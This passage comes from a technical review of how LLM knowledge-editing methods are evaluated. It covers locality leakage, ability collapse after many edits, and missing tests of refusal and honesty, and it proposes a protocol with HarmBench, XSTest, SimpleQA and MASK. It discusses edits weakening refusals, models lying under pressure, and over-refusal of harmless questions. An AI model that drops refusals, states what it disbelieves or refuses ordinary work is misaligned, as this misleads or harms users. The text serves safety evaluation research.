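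Using an LLM to judge answers makes the score depend less on their format, but the score alone still doesn't show whether editing made the model better or worse. Gu and colleagues used an LLM judge on ZsRE, where UltraEdit scored 40.1% on unrelated questions with Llama-3 and RLEdit scored 24.5%. They give no judged score for the unedited model, so it isn't clear whether 40.1% is a gain or a loss. The 33% that Liu and colleagues found came from a different judge, so it isn't directly comparable.

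Two more tests would settle most of this. One is to put a few example questions with short answers before each unrelated question and retest the unedited model. If its score reaches about 69%, format explains the first rise. The other is to take only the unrelated questions that the original model answered correctly, remove any whose facts appear in the stream, and report how many the edited model gets wrong.

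### Perfect locality from an editor that does little

An editing method can agree closely with the original model even when its edits rarely work. GRACE gives exactly the original answer to any question that doesn't trigger a stored correction, so its locality can be perfect. But in free-generation tests by Yang and colleagues, its edits to QAEdit questions succeeded less than 3% of the time. Its corrections also fail to appear when a user rewords the edited question slightly.

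In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, WISE barely changed Qwen2.5's outputs on CounterFact. Its top-1 overlap was 99.4%, the best of the nine editors tested on that model, but its reliability was 13.8%, compared with 13.7% for the unedited model. Locality is worth comparing only between editors whose edits work about equally well.

### Leakage when the edited subject comes up

In every test so far, the unrelated question appears on its own. In a conversation, a user might mention the edited subject and then ask about something else. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium to place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

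They turned this into a test called CounterFact+, which puts the edit statement in front of each neighbour prompt. For the edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, one prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model should still prefer French. These are the neighbour scores after single edits:

| Model and editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
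|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |

The unedited models also lose 20 points or more, probably because language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared in the prompt. The effect of editing is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited models' scores on the same prompts. For MEMIT on GPT-J, that gap is 1 point on CounterFact and 23 on CounterFact+. For constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, it grows only from 4 points to 9. The best-scoring editor changes from MEMIT on CounterFact to constrained fine-tuning on CounterFact+.

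ROME and MEMIT may leak because they tie the new answer to the subject's name. A mention of the name anywhere in the prompt can activate the edit, which can then affect later words. Constrained fine-tuning leaks less, partly because its edits are less effective. In tests by Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, they carried over to only 48.7% of rewordings, compared with 96.4% for ROME.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured KL divergence on the neighbour prompts, because the neighbour score compares only two answers. In the Louvre example, the edit made "Vatican" more likely as well as "Rome", which comparing only Paris and Rome would not show. On GPT-J, adding the edit statement raised KL divergence about elevenfold for MEMIT and fivefold for ROME, but by only about 60% for constrained fine-tuning. The published values are thousands of times smaller than those of Liu and colleagues,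 perhaps because the software averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing. The two papers' figures therefore aren't comparable.

CounterFact+ has so far covered only single edits to older models. Extending it to a stream of edits would be simple. After the last edit, the tester would put each edit's statement before its neighbour prompts and run both the edited and original models on the same text. A variant could mention the subject without the new answer, such as "Danielle Darrieux was an actress. The native language of Montesquieu is". The prompt would then contain no "English" for the model to copy, so a shift towards English compared with the original model would be much stronger evidence that the edit had leaked.

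## What papers check beyond the three metrics, and what they leave out

Reliability, generality and locality are all measured with questions about facts. An edited model also has to write readable text, do arithmetic and refuse harmful requests, and an editor could damage any of these abilities without lowering the three scores. Many papers therefore also check the quality of the model's text or its general ability. Few check truthfulness, and even fewer check whether the model refuses harmful requests.

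### Fluency, consistency and perplexity

Meng and colleagues scored free text in their original tests of ROME. The tester gives the edited model an opening, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and lets it continue. As Pohl and colleagues describe the two scores, *fluency* is the entropy of the word pairs and triples in the text, and *consistency* is the text's similarity to a Wikipedia article about the target, in this case basketball. For word pairs, the entropy is

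entropy = −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

where f(k) is the share of the text's pairs that are pair k. "Canada Canada Canada Canada" contains one pair three times, so its entropy is 0. A nine-word text with eight different pairs has an entropy of 3.

A low fluency score shows that a model is repeating itself, which is a common kind of collapse. But random words have few repeated pairs, so they score as well as a good sentence. Consistency depends on content, but text that fits the target scores well even if the target is false.

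Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text that somebody else wrote. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and a sharp rise after editing is a warning sign of collapse. Because it averages over many tokens, it can hide a change that affects only a few kinds of request.

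### Tests of general ability

Recent papers on long edit streams mostly draw on the same few ability tests:

| Test | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| SST | whether a film review is positive or negative |
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same |
| NLI, RTE | whether one sentence follows from another |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical |
| MMLU | which option answers an exam question |

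Gu and colleagues ran four tests (SST, MMLU, MRPC and NLI) on Llama-3 after 20,000 ZsRE edits. The model edited with UltraEdit scored almost the same as the unedited model. Fine-tuning and AlphaEdit caused large drops in score on all four tests, and RLEdit caused a clear drop on NLI. The paper concludes that UltraEdit does not increase the risk of hallucination, but a model has no chance to make up a fact in any of the four tests.

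UltraEdit's score on MRPC rose. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to the editor having to generalise across rewordings. That explanation is weak, because UltraEdit computes its updates only from the edit prompts, not from the rewordings. Training the model to give short answers could also have raised the score.

The UltraEdit paper reports no ability tests after two million edits, which it acknowledges as a limitation. The model it tested had received 20,000 edits. At 100 edits per update, that is 200 updates, compared with about 20,000 for the final model. The missing tests would have taken little time compared with the editing. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that MMLU took 103 minutes on Llama-2-7B with fast serving software, whereas two million edits take about 39 hours at UltraEdit's published speed.

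The same gap appears in *More Edits, More Stable*, which tests its editor, StableEdit, on up to two million edits but reports ability scores only up to 30,000. Up to that point, the edited model's scores stay close to the unedited model's on five tests. Wang and colleagues ran six tests on streams of up to 20,000 edits. HiEdit's scores were still comparable to the unedited model's on most tests after 10,000 edits, while most other editors' scores fell sharply after 5,000.

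Scores on general language tests depend on the set-up as well as the editor. Pohl and colleagues ran these tests alongside their editing tests and found that the choice of metric and batch size could change how the editors ranked on both.

Every test in the table above has a label or a letter as its answer. A model could pass them all and still have lost the ability to write a long explanation, solve a problem in several steps or follow detailed instructions.

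### Collapse after dozens of edits

The 2024 study by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind EtCon) is an early exception to these narrow checks. It covers the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, GPT-2 XL, and six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the main tests, the researchers applied CounterFact edits one at a time without resetting the model, then ran MMLU, GSM8K (arithmetic problems), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and CommonsenseQA (everyday questions).

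These are some of the results for the base version of Llama-2-7B:

| Editor | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.9% | 14.4% | 40.0% | 59.2% |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 38.2% | 56.3% |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 28.4% | 20.3% |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 37.7% | 53.7% |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
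| MEND | 1,000 | 45.7% | 16.0% | 39.8% | 58.6% |

MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The edited models could score 0% because they had to write their answers, and after enough edits they no longer wrote any of the options.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the model lost less than two points on MMLU but nearly a third of its GSM8K score after 100 MEMIT edits. This contradicts their conclusion that editing affects all abilities about equally. An evaluation that used only MMLU would have shown almost no damage.

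One GSM8K problem illustrates the damage from editing. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third. The unedited model correctly calculated a total of 366. After 50 edits, the model answered 9 with ROME and 306 with MEMIT, both in readable sentences, so a fluency score wouldn't detect the errors. After 100 ROME edits, the model had collapsed.

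Li and colleagues also applied 10,000 successive edits to Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL with three locate-then-edit methods, ROME, MEMIT and PMET. The edited models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which the team calls the "muting effect". With KN, an editor that changes individual neurons, Llama-2-7B produced repetitive fragments after just ten edits.

Some of the results need care:

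- **MEND.** The study didn't score reliability. MEND's stable scores could mean that it edits safely or that its edits changed very little.
- **GRACE.** Llama-2-7B scored 0% on all four tests after 100 GRACE edits. This is hard to reconcile with an editor that leaves the weights unchanged, and *HoReN* reports locality of 1.00 for GRACE on several models after 10,000 edits.
- **Chat models.** Li and colleagues say that models trained on instructions decline more slowly. ROME's published scores for the chat version of Llama-2 are nearly identical to those for the base version, including the same 15.3% on GSM8K after one edit, although the unedited chat model scored 20.3%. Some of the rows may therefore come from the wrong model.
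- **Model size.** They also say that larger models resist damage better. But after ten ROME edits, the Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters still scored 25.5% and 22.7% on MMLU, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion had fallen below 3%.

The paper's general conclusion that most editors are suitable for no more than a few dozen edits is out of date, because UltraEdit, StableEdit and HiEdit all preserve ability scores over thousands of edits. The papers on these newer editors did not repeat the earlier paper's safety tests, so they don't show whether its safety findings are also out of date.

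### Safety scores that rise as the model breaks

Li and colleagues measured safety with two tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a common misconception, and the model chooses among printed answers. ToxiGen presents statements about groups of people, and the model classifies each one as hateful or not. Each cell gives accuracy on TruthfulQA, then on ToxiGen:

| Editor | Edits | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
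|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.2% / 42.8% | 30.2% / 51.8% | 28.2% / 42.5% | 39.2% / 49.0% |
| ROME | 20 | 24.1% / 42.8% | 29.1% / 48.7% | 27.4% / 42.5% | 38.7% / 47.4% |
| ROME | 50 | 24.1% / 41.0% | 25.0% / 49.6% | 23.5% / 42.5% | 26.4% / 45.0% |
| ROME | 100 | 27.3% / 49.8% | 29.7% / 51.4% | 25.1% / 56.7% | 28.3% / 52.5% |
| MEMIT | 20 | 24.6% / 43.1% | 30.0% / 50.2% | 27.9% / 42.6% | 39.2% / 49.1% |
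| MEMIT | 50 | 24.0% / 43.1% | 28.2% / 51.5% | 26.7% / 43.1% | 38.1% / 47.7% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 19.2% / 43.2% | 24.7% / 49.0% | 23.8% / 46.3% | 23.5% / 58.4% |
| KN | 50 | 24.0% / 56.7% | 24.0% / 45.9% | 25.6% / 56.7% | not reported |

Most of the changes measured after 20 edits are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score of 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. By 50 edits, ROME had clearly lowered some models' TruthfulQA scores, including Mistral-7B-Instruct's by almost 13 points. That model's MMLU score had also fallen, from 53.5% to 41.2%, so a general loss of ability may explain its lower TruthfulQA score.

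After 100 ROME edits, Llama-2-7B could no longer answer MMLU questions, yet both of its safety scores were higher than before editing. Li and colleagues suspect that such gains reflect severe disruption of the model's knowledge.

A broken model can score well by luck on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen because it doesn't have to write an answer, as it does on MMLU. Instead, the tester compares the probabilities that the model gives to fixed options and takes the highest as its choice. Even a broken model assigns these probabilities, so it always has an answer to score.

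On ToxiGen, badly damaged models often score exactly 43.33% or 56.67%, which add up to 100%. A model that gave every statement the same label would produce this pattern, scoring 56.67% with the more common label and 43.33% with the other. Both unedited base models score below 43%, so an edited model could score about 14 points higher than its base model by always giving the more common label.

Parts of the table may also contain copying errors. On Llama-2-7B, the figures for PMET are the same as those for ROME up to 100 edits, and the chat model's scores after 100 ROME edits also appear under MEND and PMET with fewer edits.

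Even with perfect data, neither TruthfulQA nor ToxiGen would measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues say they aim to study how edited models handle malicious prompts, but neither test contains requests for harmful help or lets the model write a reply. A model can recognise a statement as hateful and still write a similar one when asked, or misclassify many statements and still refuse to help someone make a weapon.

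CounterFact edits teach the model false statements, so a lower TruthfulQA score could result from learning falsehoods rather than from editing itself. Repeating the test with edits that teach true statements would separate the two explanations.

### What a sample of benchmarks and papers measures

The next table compares eight datasets and papers: the two classic datasets, the two largest benchmarks, three recent editors tested on long streams of edits, and the 2024 study by Li and colleagues. They are a convenience sample of the literature on lifelong editing. The entries for papers describe the experiments in each paper's main text.

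"Truthfulness" means a separate test of whether the model accepts or repeats falsehoods. "Abstention" means credit for saying that it doesn't know.

| Benchmark or paper | General ability | Truthfulness | Abstention | Refusal | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | no | no | no | no | no |
| CounterFact | text quality only | no | no | no | no |
| WikiBigEdit | no | no | no | no | no |
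| UltraEdit and UltraEditBench | four tests, 20,000 edits | no | no | no | no |
| *More Edits, More Stable* | five tests, up to 30,000 edits | no | no | no | no |
| HiEdit | six tests, up to 20,000 edits | no | no | no | no |
| *HoReN* | no | no | no | no | no |
| Li and colleagues | four tests, up to 1,000 edits | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | no | no | ToxiGen, classification only |

General ability is the only extra check that several of these papers share. None of them tests refusal or abstention, and the closest any comes to testing for harmful output is having the model label text that someone else wrote.

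Several papers mention safety. *More Edits, More Stable* gives improved safety as one reason for lifelong editing. Gu and colleagues say that UltraEditBench evaluates the "precision, generalization, and safety" of editing methods. The edit prompts test precision and the rewordings test generalization, so "safety" can only refer to the unrelated questions.

Making an edit safely includes preserving unrelated facts, but UltraEditBench doesn't measure this directly, because its score compares the edited model's answers with recorded ones. The benchmark also contains no harmful requests, so it can't detect whether editing affects refusals, although Gu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that fast editing makes it easier for malicious users to "compromise safety alignment at scale".

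### Evidence on refusal and harmful output

Few papers seem to measure refusal directly after ordinary factual edits, though work on other topics may include such measurements. The closest example is *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), which measures the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) for Llama-2 after editing with ROME. The tests are part of an evaluation of SafeInfer, a method for making models safer, and they use only one editor and one model because the aim was to find out how editing affects safety.

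This shows that editing researchers could run such a test with existing collections of harmful requests. The results are relevant to routine updates only if the edited facts were harmless, and to lifelong editing only if the edits accumulated in a single model.

Studies of deliberately harmful edits, such as *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), count unsafe outputs, but they measure what an attacker can achieve rather than the effects of correcting a fact.

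Research on fine-tuning gives a stronger reason for concern. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can disrupt refusals. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned all of a model's parameters on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of instructions with answers, then tested the model on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

The paper tests whether the damage to refusals came from particular examples that pull the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. Choosing the examples with the least conflict lowered the attack success rate, the share of requests that got harmful answers, from 83.0% to 54.2% in one condition, but the rate stayed above 52% in every condition. The paper concludes that the general drift from harmless fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals.

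Factual editing could be safer than the fine-tuning in that experiment because most editors change only selected layers, many include a term that protects other behavior, and the training examples are much shorter than typical instruction data. It could also be more dangerous, since a long stream may contain thousands of times as many changes as the experiment's 100 examples, and some editors are themselves forms of fine-tuning. The study makes it a realistic possibility that edited models lose refusals, but it can't show how often this happens.

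### How good scores can coexist with lost refusals

Whether the three metrics could miss a loss of refusals depends on four premises:

1. Reliability, generality and locality depend only on the model's answers to edit prompts, rewordings and unrelated questions.
2. In the standard datasets, these are factual questions or statements with a fixed answer, and a safe model should answer all of them.
3. Two models that give the same answers to these questions get the same scores, however differently they respond to everything else.
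4. Editing can change a model's responses to harmful requests without a matching change in its answers to short factual questions.

If all four hold, an edited model can have excellent scores even if it refuses far fewer harmful requests than before. Suppose a model declines 95 of 100 harmful requests before editing and 40 afterwards. If 90% of its edits succeed and its answers to the benchmark's unrelated questions are unchanged, its reliability is 90% and its locality is 100%. It would get the same scores if it still declined 95.

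The first premise follows from the formulas, and the third follows from the first. The second describes what the datasets contain. Even WikiBigEdit's persona questions ask for an ordinary fact.

The fourth is an empirical claim that nobody has tested on a long edit stream. The fine-tuning and MEMIT results make it plausible. With MEMIT, GSM8K scores fell much further than MMLU scores, which shows that editing can harm one kind of behavior while leaving another almost intact.

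A change in answer format could make the problem harder to spot. The rise in UltraEdit's locality scores suggests that thousands of edits may train a model to start with a short answer instead of an introductory phrase. Refusals also tend to start with set phrases, such as "I can't help with that." If editing makes such openings less likely in general, it could weaken refusals while raising the locality score. This is a conjecture, but a test on harmful requests could easily check it.

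The premises apply less strongly to editors that don't change the original weights. For example, a model edited with HoReN could stop refusing a harmful request only if the request falsely matched a stored edit. Locality tests check for false matches on trivia questions but not on harmful requests, which may mention the same people or places as the edits.

One could argue that general measures of drift would catch the problem. If refusals fail because the whole model has moved away from its original state, KL divergence or top-k overlap on unrelated questions should show the change first. The fine-tuning study offers some support for this, since it attributes much of the damage to general drift.

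But drift measures usually use the same kinds of factual questions, so the third premise applies to them too. They can show that a model has changed without showing whether it still refuses. Harmless changes also increase measured drift. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, even fairly conservative editing methods changed the first token of about half of Llama-3's answers to ZsRE's unrelated questions, so a tester can't identify which models have lost their refusals from a large change alone. Very low drift would be more reassuring, but nobody has established how low it would have to be.

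Ability tests have the same limitation. A sharp fall in a model's MMLU score is a good reason to suspect other damage, but a stable score doesn't rule it out.

### False targets and "I don't know"

Another problem is that CounterFact counts false statements as correct, so a model with 100% reliability gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one on every edit prompt.

Wang and colleagues also applied a stricter test to CounterFact, checking whether the target's tokens were the model's top choices. The unedited Llama-3-8B scored 1.0%, and after 8,000 edits with HiEdit it scored 31.7%. This is a large improvement in editing, but it also means the model became less truthful, because CounterFact's targets are false answers.

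The consistency score extends this to longer text. After an edit that moves Pierre Curie from physics to medicine, a model scores higher if what it writes about him resembles articles about people who work in medicine. A model that mentioned his work in physics, or pointed out the contradiction, would tend to score lower. Similarly, when a model in the EtCon study corrected Fernando Santos's citizenship back to Portugal, the study counted this as a failure to complete the edit, even though the correction was true.

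False targets help testers attribute a new answer to the editor, and the edited model isn't obviously being dishonest. Honesty means saying what one believes, so if an edit really replaced the model's belief about Curie, "medicine" would be a sincere mistake. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts often fail under challenge, which suggests that the replacement is sometimes incomplete. CounterFact's scores don't show whether a model has adopted the falsehood or repeats it while still holding the true fact elsewhere.

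Standard scoring also gives "I don't know" the same mark as a confident false answer. Reliability and generality count only answers that match the target, and the LLM judge that Gu and colleagues use has no grade between correct and incorrect.

Suppose two edited models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gives false answers to the other 40, and the second says it doesn't know. Both score 60%. If the second model guessed instead and got two of the 40 right, its score would rise to 62%, even though it would now give 38 false answers. Researchers who choose an editor by such scores may favour models that guess.

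Under teacher forcing, a model can't give a complete abstention. If it starts with "I", as in "I don't know", the tester replaces that token with the correct one, and the model can still earn partial credit for the rest of the target.

Success on FEVER in an editing test doesn't show that a model recognises when evidence is missing, because the model only has to reproduce the label on record. Gu and colleagues describe FEVER as a test of whether a model can confirm a claim, reject it or abstain, because the original dataset includes the label "Not Enough Information", but in an editing test that label is a target like any other.

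Locality can give some credit for abstention, but only when it measures agreement with the original model. If the original and edited models both answer "I don't know", their answers agree. If locality is scored against reference answers instead, both are counted as wrong. An editor that makes a cautious model guess can then appear to improve its unrelated knowledge, because some of the guesses will be right.

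## Adding refusal, honesty and harm tests to an editing run

To find out whether factual edits change a model's refusals, honesty or harmful output, a tester can save the model at fixed points in the stream of edits and give each saved copy the same requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless training data can weaken safety, did something similar for fine-tuning. It tested LoRA-trained models on three sets of harmful requests and followed some of the models for 1,000 training steps. No editing study described so far has done this over a long stream of ordinary facts, so the procedure below is a proposal built from existing tests, not an established practice.

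### Choosing the model and the facts

The test needs a model with safety training, because editing can't remove refusals from a model that never refused. GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and the base versions of newer models are therefore poor choices. Models trained as assistants also differ widely in how often they refuse. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *SORRY-Bench* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct carried out 22% of their potentially unsafe requests and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 carried out 67%. The Llama model is the better choice because it refuses more often, and several long editing runs already use it.

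Every test should use the model's own chat template. Xie and colleagues found that Llama-2 and Gemma complied with unsafe requests more often, by 7 to 30 percentage points, when the template's markers were missing. Editing papers often use bare prompts, so a tester who reuses their code may start with a model that refuses less than it should, even before any edits.

The edits should be harmless and true, which rules out CounterFact. QAEdit is suitable, except that it contains all of SimpleQA, one of the tests proposed here. Removing SimpleQA's questions from the edit stream leaves 14,923 questions, enough for 10,000 edits.

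### What each instrument scores

| Instrument | What the tester sends | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests in text | how often the model attempts the harmful task |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 potentially unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics | how often the model gives substantial help |
| XSTest | 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts | how often the model refuses without good reason |
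| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions | correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions |
| MASK | 1,000 public scenarios that give the model a reason to lie | how often the model contradicts its own belief |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench overlap, so one of them is enough. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) was designed to compare methods of attacking models, but it also tests each request exactly as written. An editing test needs only these direct requests, because it measures whether an ordinary user would get more harmful answers after editing.

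Of HarmBench's 400 text requests, 200 stand alone, 100 come with background text and 100 ask for copyrighted material. The copyright requests need separate reporting because a response to them counts as harmful only if it reproduces the protected text, which a model damaged by editing may no longer be able to do. For the other requests, a faulty attempt still counts as harmful, so the score depends less on the model's ability.

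HarmBench is still used, but not always in its original form. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the reply length at 512 tokens after finding that length alone could change phrase-matching results by up to 30%. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) uses the same number of requests but with 256-token replies and an LLM judge, so its refusal rates aren't directly comparable.

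SORRY-Bench covers its topics more evenly, and its judge takes less compute to run. *Safety Offset Learning* and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) both use it on fine-tuned models. Most models answer requests on some of its topics, such as legal advice, which a developer may want to allow. A tester can leave those topics out of the main score.

The run includes XSTest, which has harmless questions such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* that Llama-2-70b-chat with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. If editing lowers refusals on both harmful and harmless requests, the model has probably become less inclined to refuse in general. If editing lowers refusals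 only on harmful requests, the damage is more specific.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) still uses XSTest's harmless questions, with GPT-5.1 as a judge. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), disagreement over the labels mainly concerns safe but sensitive prompts, such as some questions about privacy. XSTest is also small and contains only single English questions, so a good score on it is weak evidence of good judgement elsewhere.

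SimpleQA fills the gap left by editing scores that treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They suggest a score that subtracts a penalty p for each wrong answer:

score = (correct − p × incorrect) / number of questions

With a penalty of p = 1 for each wrong answer, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right scores 0.20 if it answers the rest wrongly and 0.60 if it abstains on them.

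The original SimpleQA questions have known faults. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% have errors, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Their cleaned set of 1,000 questions is the better choice, but editing researchers were still using the full set in 2026, through QAEdit.

SimpleQA is very hard for small models. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% right and abstained on only 0.9%. The number of correct answers may therefore be of little use for judging an edited model with 8 billion parameters. A shift from abstentions to wrong answers would be more informative.

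### Honesty under pressure

MASK tests whether a model says what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use three steps:

1. Put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts, also ask two related questions to check that the belief is consistent.
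3. Have an LLM judge work out what each reply claims, then compare the claim made under pressure with the belief.

This suits edited models because the comparison is with the model's own belief rather than the truth, so a fully adopted false edit doesn't count as a lie. However, *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the six kinds of scenario supplies the facts in the system prompt, so there is no separate belief to elicit.

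Researchers still use MASK. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK's public test on 12 models, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 53.6% honesty for Llama-3.3-70B before any intervention.

MASK's main weakness is that a model may treat the scenario as fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a prompt in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a guard who has to report to the president. The model's reply read like a scene from a novel, describing the guard's posture and voice. When asked directly, the larger and newer of the Google models tested rated most MASK scenarios implausible as real system prompts. A lower score after editing could therefore mean that the model has become more likely to role-play. Small models also hold fewer consistent beliefs, which leaves fewer usable examples. MASK is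 probably the least reliable of these tests for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Checking first that the model still makes sense

The biggest risk is that a collapsed model may look safe because it produces no harmful text. Xie and colleagues count any reply that gives no substantial help as a refusal, even if it is nonsense. When they wrote their requests in ciphers that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 couldn't understand, the share it carried out fell from 67% to almost zero, even though the model had not become more cautious.

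The other instruments have similar problems:

| Scoring method | Likely mark for meaningless text | How the model would appear |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | no harmful attempt | safer |
| SORRY-Bench judge | refusal | safer |
| XSTest labels | compliance, since relevance doesn't matter | less over-cautious |
| SimpleQA grader | not attempted | more willing to abstain |
| MASK | no clear claim or belief, so no lie | more honest |
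| Search for phrases such as "I cannot" | no refusal found, so harmful | more dangerous |

The last row gives the rule behind one of the two safety scores in *Safety Offset Learning*. It errs in the opposite direction from the other rules, so two laboratories using different rules could reach opposite conclusions about the same broken model.

Weak models can give many unclear replies. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. In a comparison of 16 of them, GPT-4o marked 55% of the HarmBench replies as ambiguous, neither harmful nor a clear refusal. Changing whether those replies counted as safe, harmful or something in between moved a model by an average of 7.4 places in the ranking. Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the ambiguous share separately. An editing test also needs to distinguish gibberish from partial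 answers, which their category combines.

A coherence check should therefore come before any safety score. The tester could give each saved model 100 harmless requests that need a few sentences in reply, such as explaining how to repot a plant, and have a judge mark whether each answer is readable and on topic. If fewer than 90 pass, the tester records the model as collapsed and draws no conclusion from its safety scores. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, but fixing it before the run prevents anyone from choosing one to suit the results.

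A model can pass this check and still break down on some harmful requests. Each reply to those requests should get one of three labels: refusal, compliance or incoherent. An invented example shows why:

| Replies to 400 harmful requests | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 380 | 100 |
| Compliance | 20 | 20 |
| Incoherent | 0 | 280 |

The compliance rate is 5% both times, so a judge that counts every other reply as a refusal would report a 95% refusal rate both times. But among the readable replies, compliance rose from 5% to 17%.

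Dropping the incoherent replies without reporting them would also hide the collapse. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) excluded replies that broke the required format on another honesty test, and noted that one fine-tuned model had trouble keeping to that format. In an editing run, such failures may be the damage the test is meant to detect.

### Checkpoints and controls

Sensible checkpoints are 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 edits. Some editors fail within 100 edits and others only after 1,000, so a single test at either end could miss the change. With 100 edits per update, the three later checkpoints come after 1, 10 and 100 updates. Saving the weights at each checkpoint lets the tester run more tests later if a score changes suddenly.

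Three controls help to explain any change:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The unedited model, with the same prompts and settings | that the model already behaved this way |
| The same editor, restating facts the model already knows | that only new information causes the change |
| LoRA, trained on the same new facts | that the change is peculiar to the editor |

If restating known facts lowers refusals as much as teaching new ones, the cause is likely to be the editing process or the short-answer format. If it lowers them less, the result is harder to interpret, because an editor has little to change when the model already gives the target answer, and its updates may be much smaller. Reporting the total size of the weight change in both runs would show whether they are. The control also needs 10,000 questions that the model already answers correctly in free generation, which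 WikiBigEdit's half a million pairs could probably supply.

The LoRA baseline can itself weaken safety, which is why the fine-tuning studies test it. Comparing the editor with LoRA shows whether editing does more or less damage than ordinary training. For a fair comparison, LoRA should receive the same facts in the same order and batches as the editor, and learn about as many of them.

### Comparing the same requests before and after

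Because every model gets the same requests, the tester can count how many individual replies changed. Suppose a model refuses 380 of 400 harmful requests before editing. Afterwards, 30 of those refusals have become compliance, and 5 requests that it used to answer now get a refusal. All the replies are coherent:

| | Refuses after | Complies after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before | 350 | 30 | 380 |
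| Complied before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 355 | 45 | 400 |

Refusal falls from 95% to 88.75%. McNemar's test asks whether the changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain. If editing had no overall effect, a changed reply would be equally likely to go either way. With b as the number of refusals lost and c as the number gained, the statistic without continuity correction is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 5)² / (30 + 5) = 625 / 35 ≈ 17.9

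By chance, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time and a value of 17.9 or more about twice in 100,000, so chance is a poor explanation. The formula doesn't use the 365 unchanged replies. Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated samples would give a statistic of only about 10.5, because it ignores that the requests were identical.

Now suppose that 8 refusals become compliance and 4 answers become refusals. Refusal falls from 95% to 94%, and the statistic is 16/12, or about 1.3, well within the range of chance. With so few changes, an exact binomial test is more accurate and gives a probability of about 39%. This doesn't prove that the edits were harmless, because a test with 400 requests can easily miss a loss of one point.

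The size of the loss matters as well as the statistic. In the first example, the loss is 6.25 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.4 to 9.1. If some replies are incoherent, the tester can apply the formula only to requests that got coherent replies both times and report how many requests this excludes.

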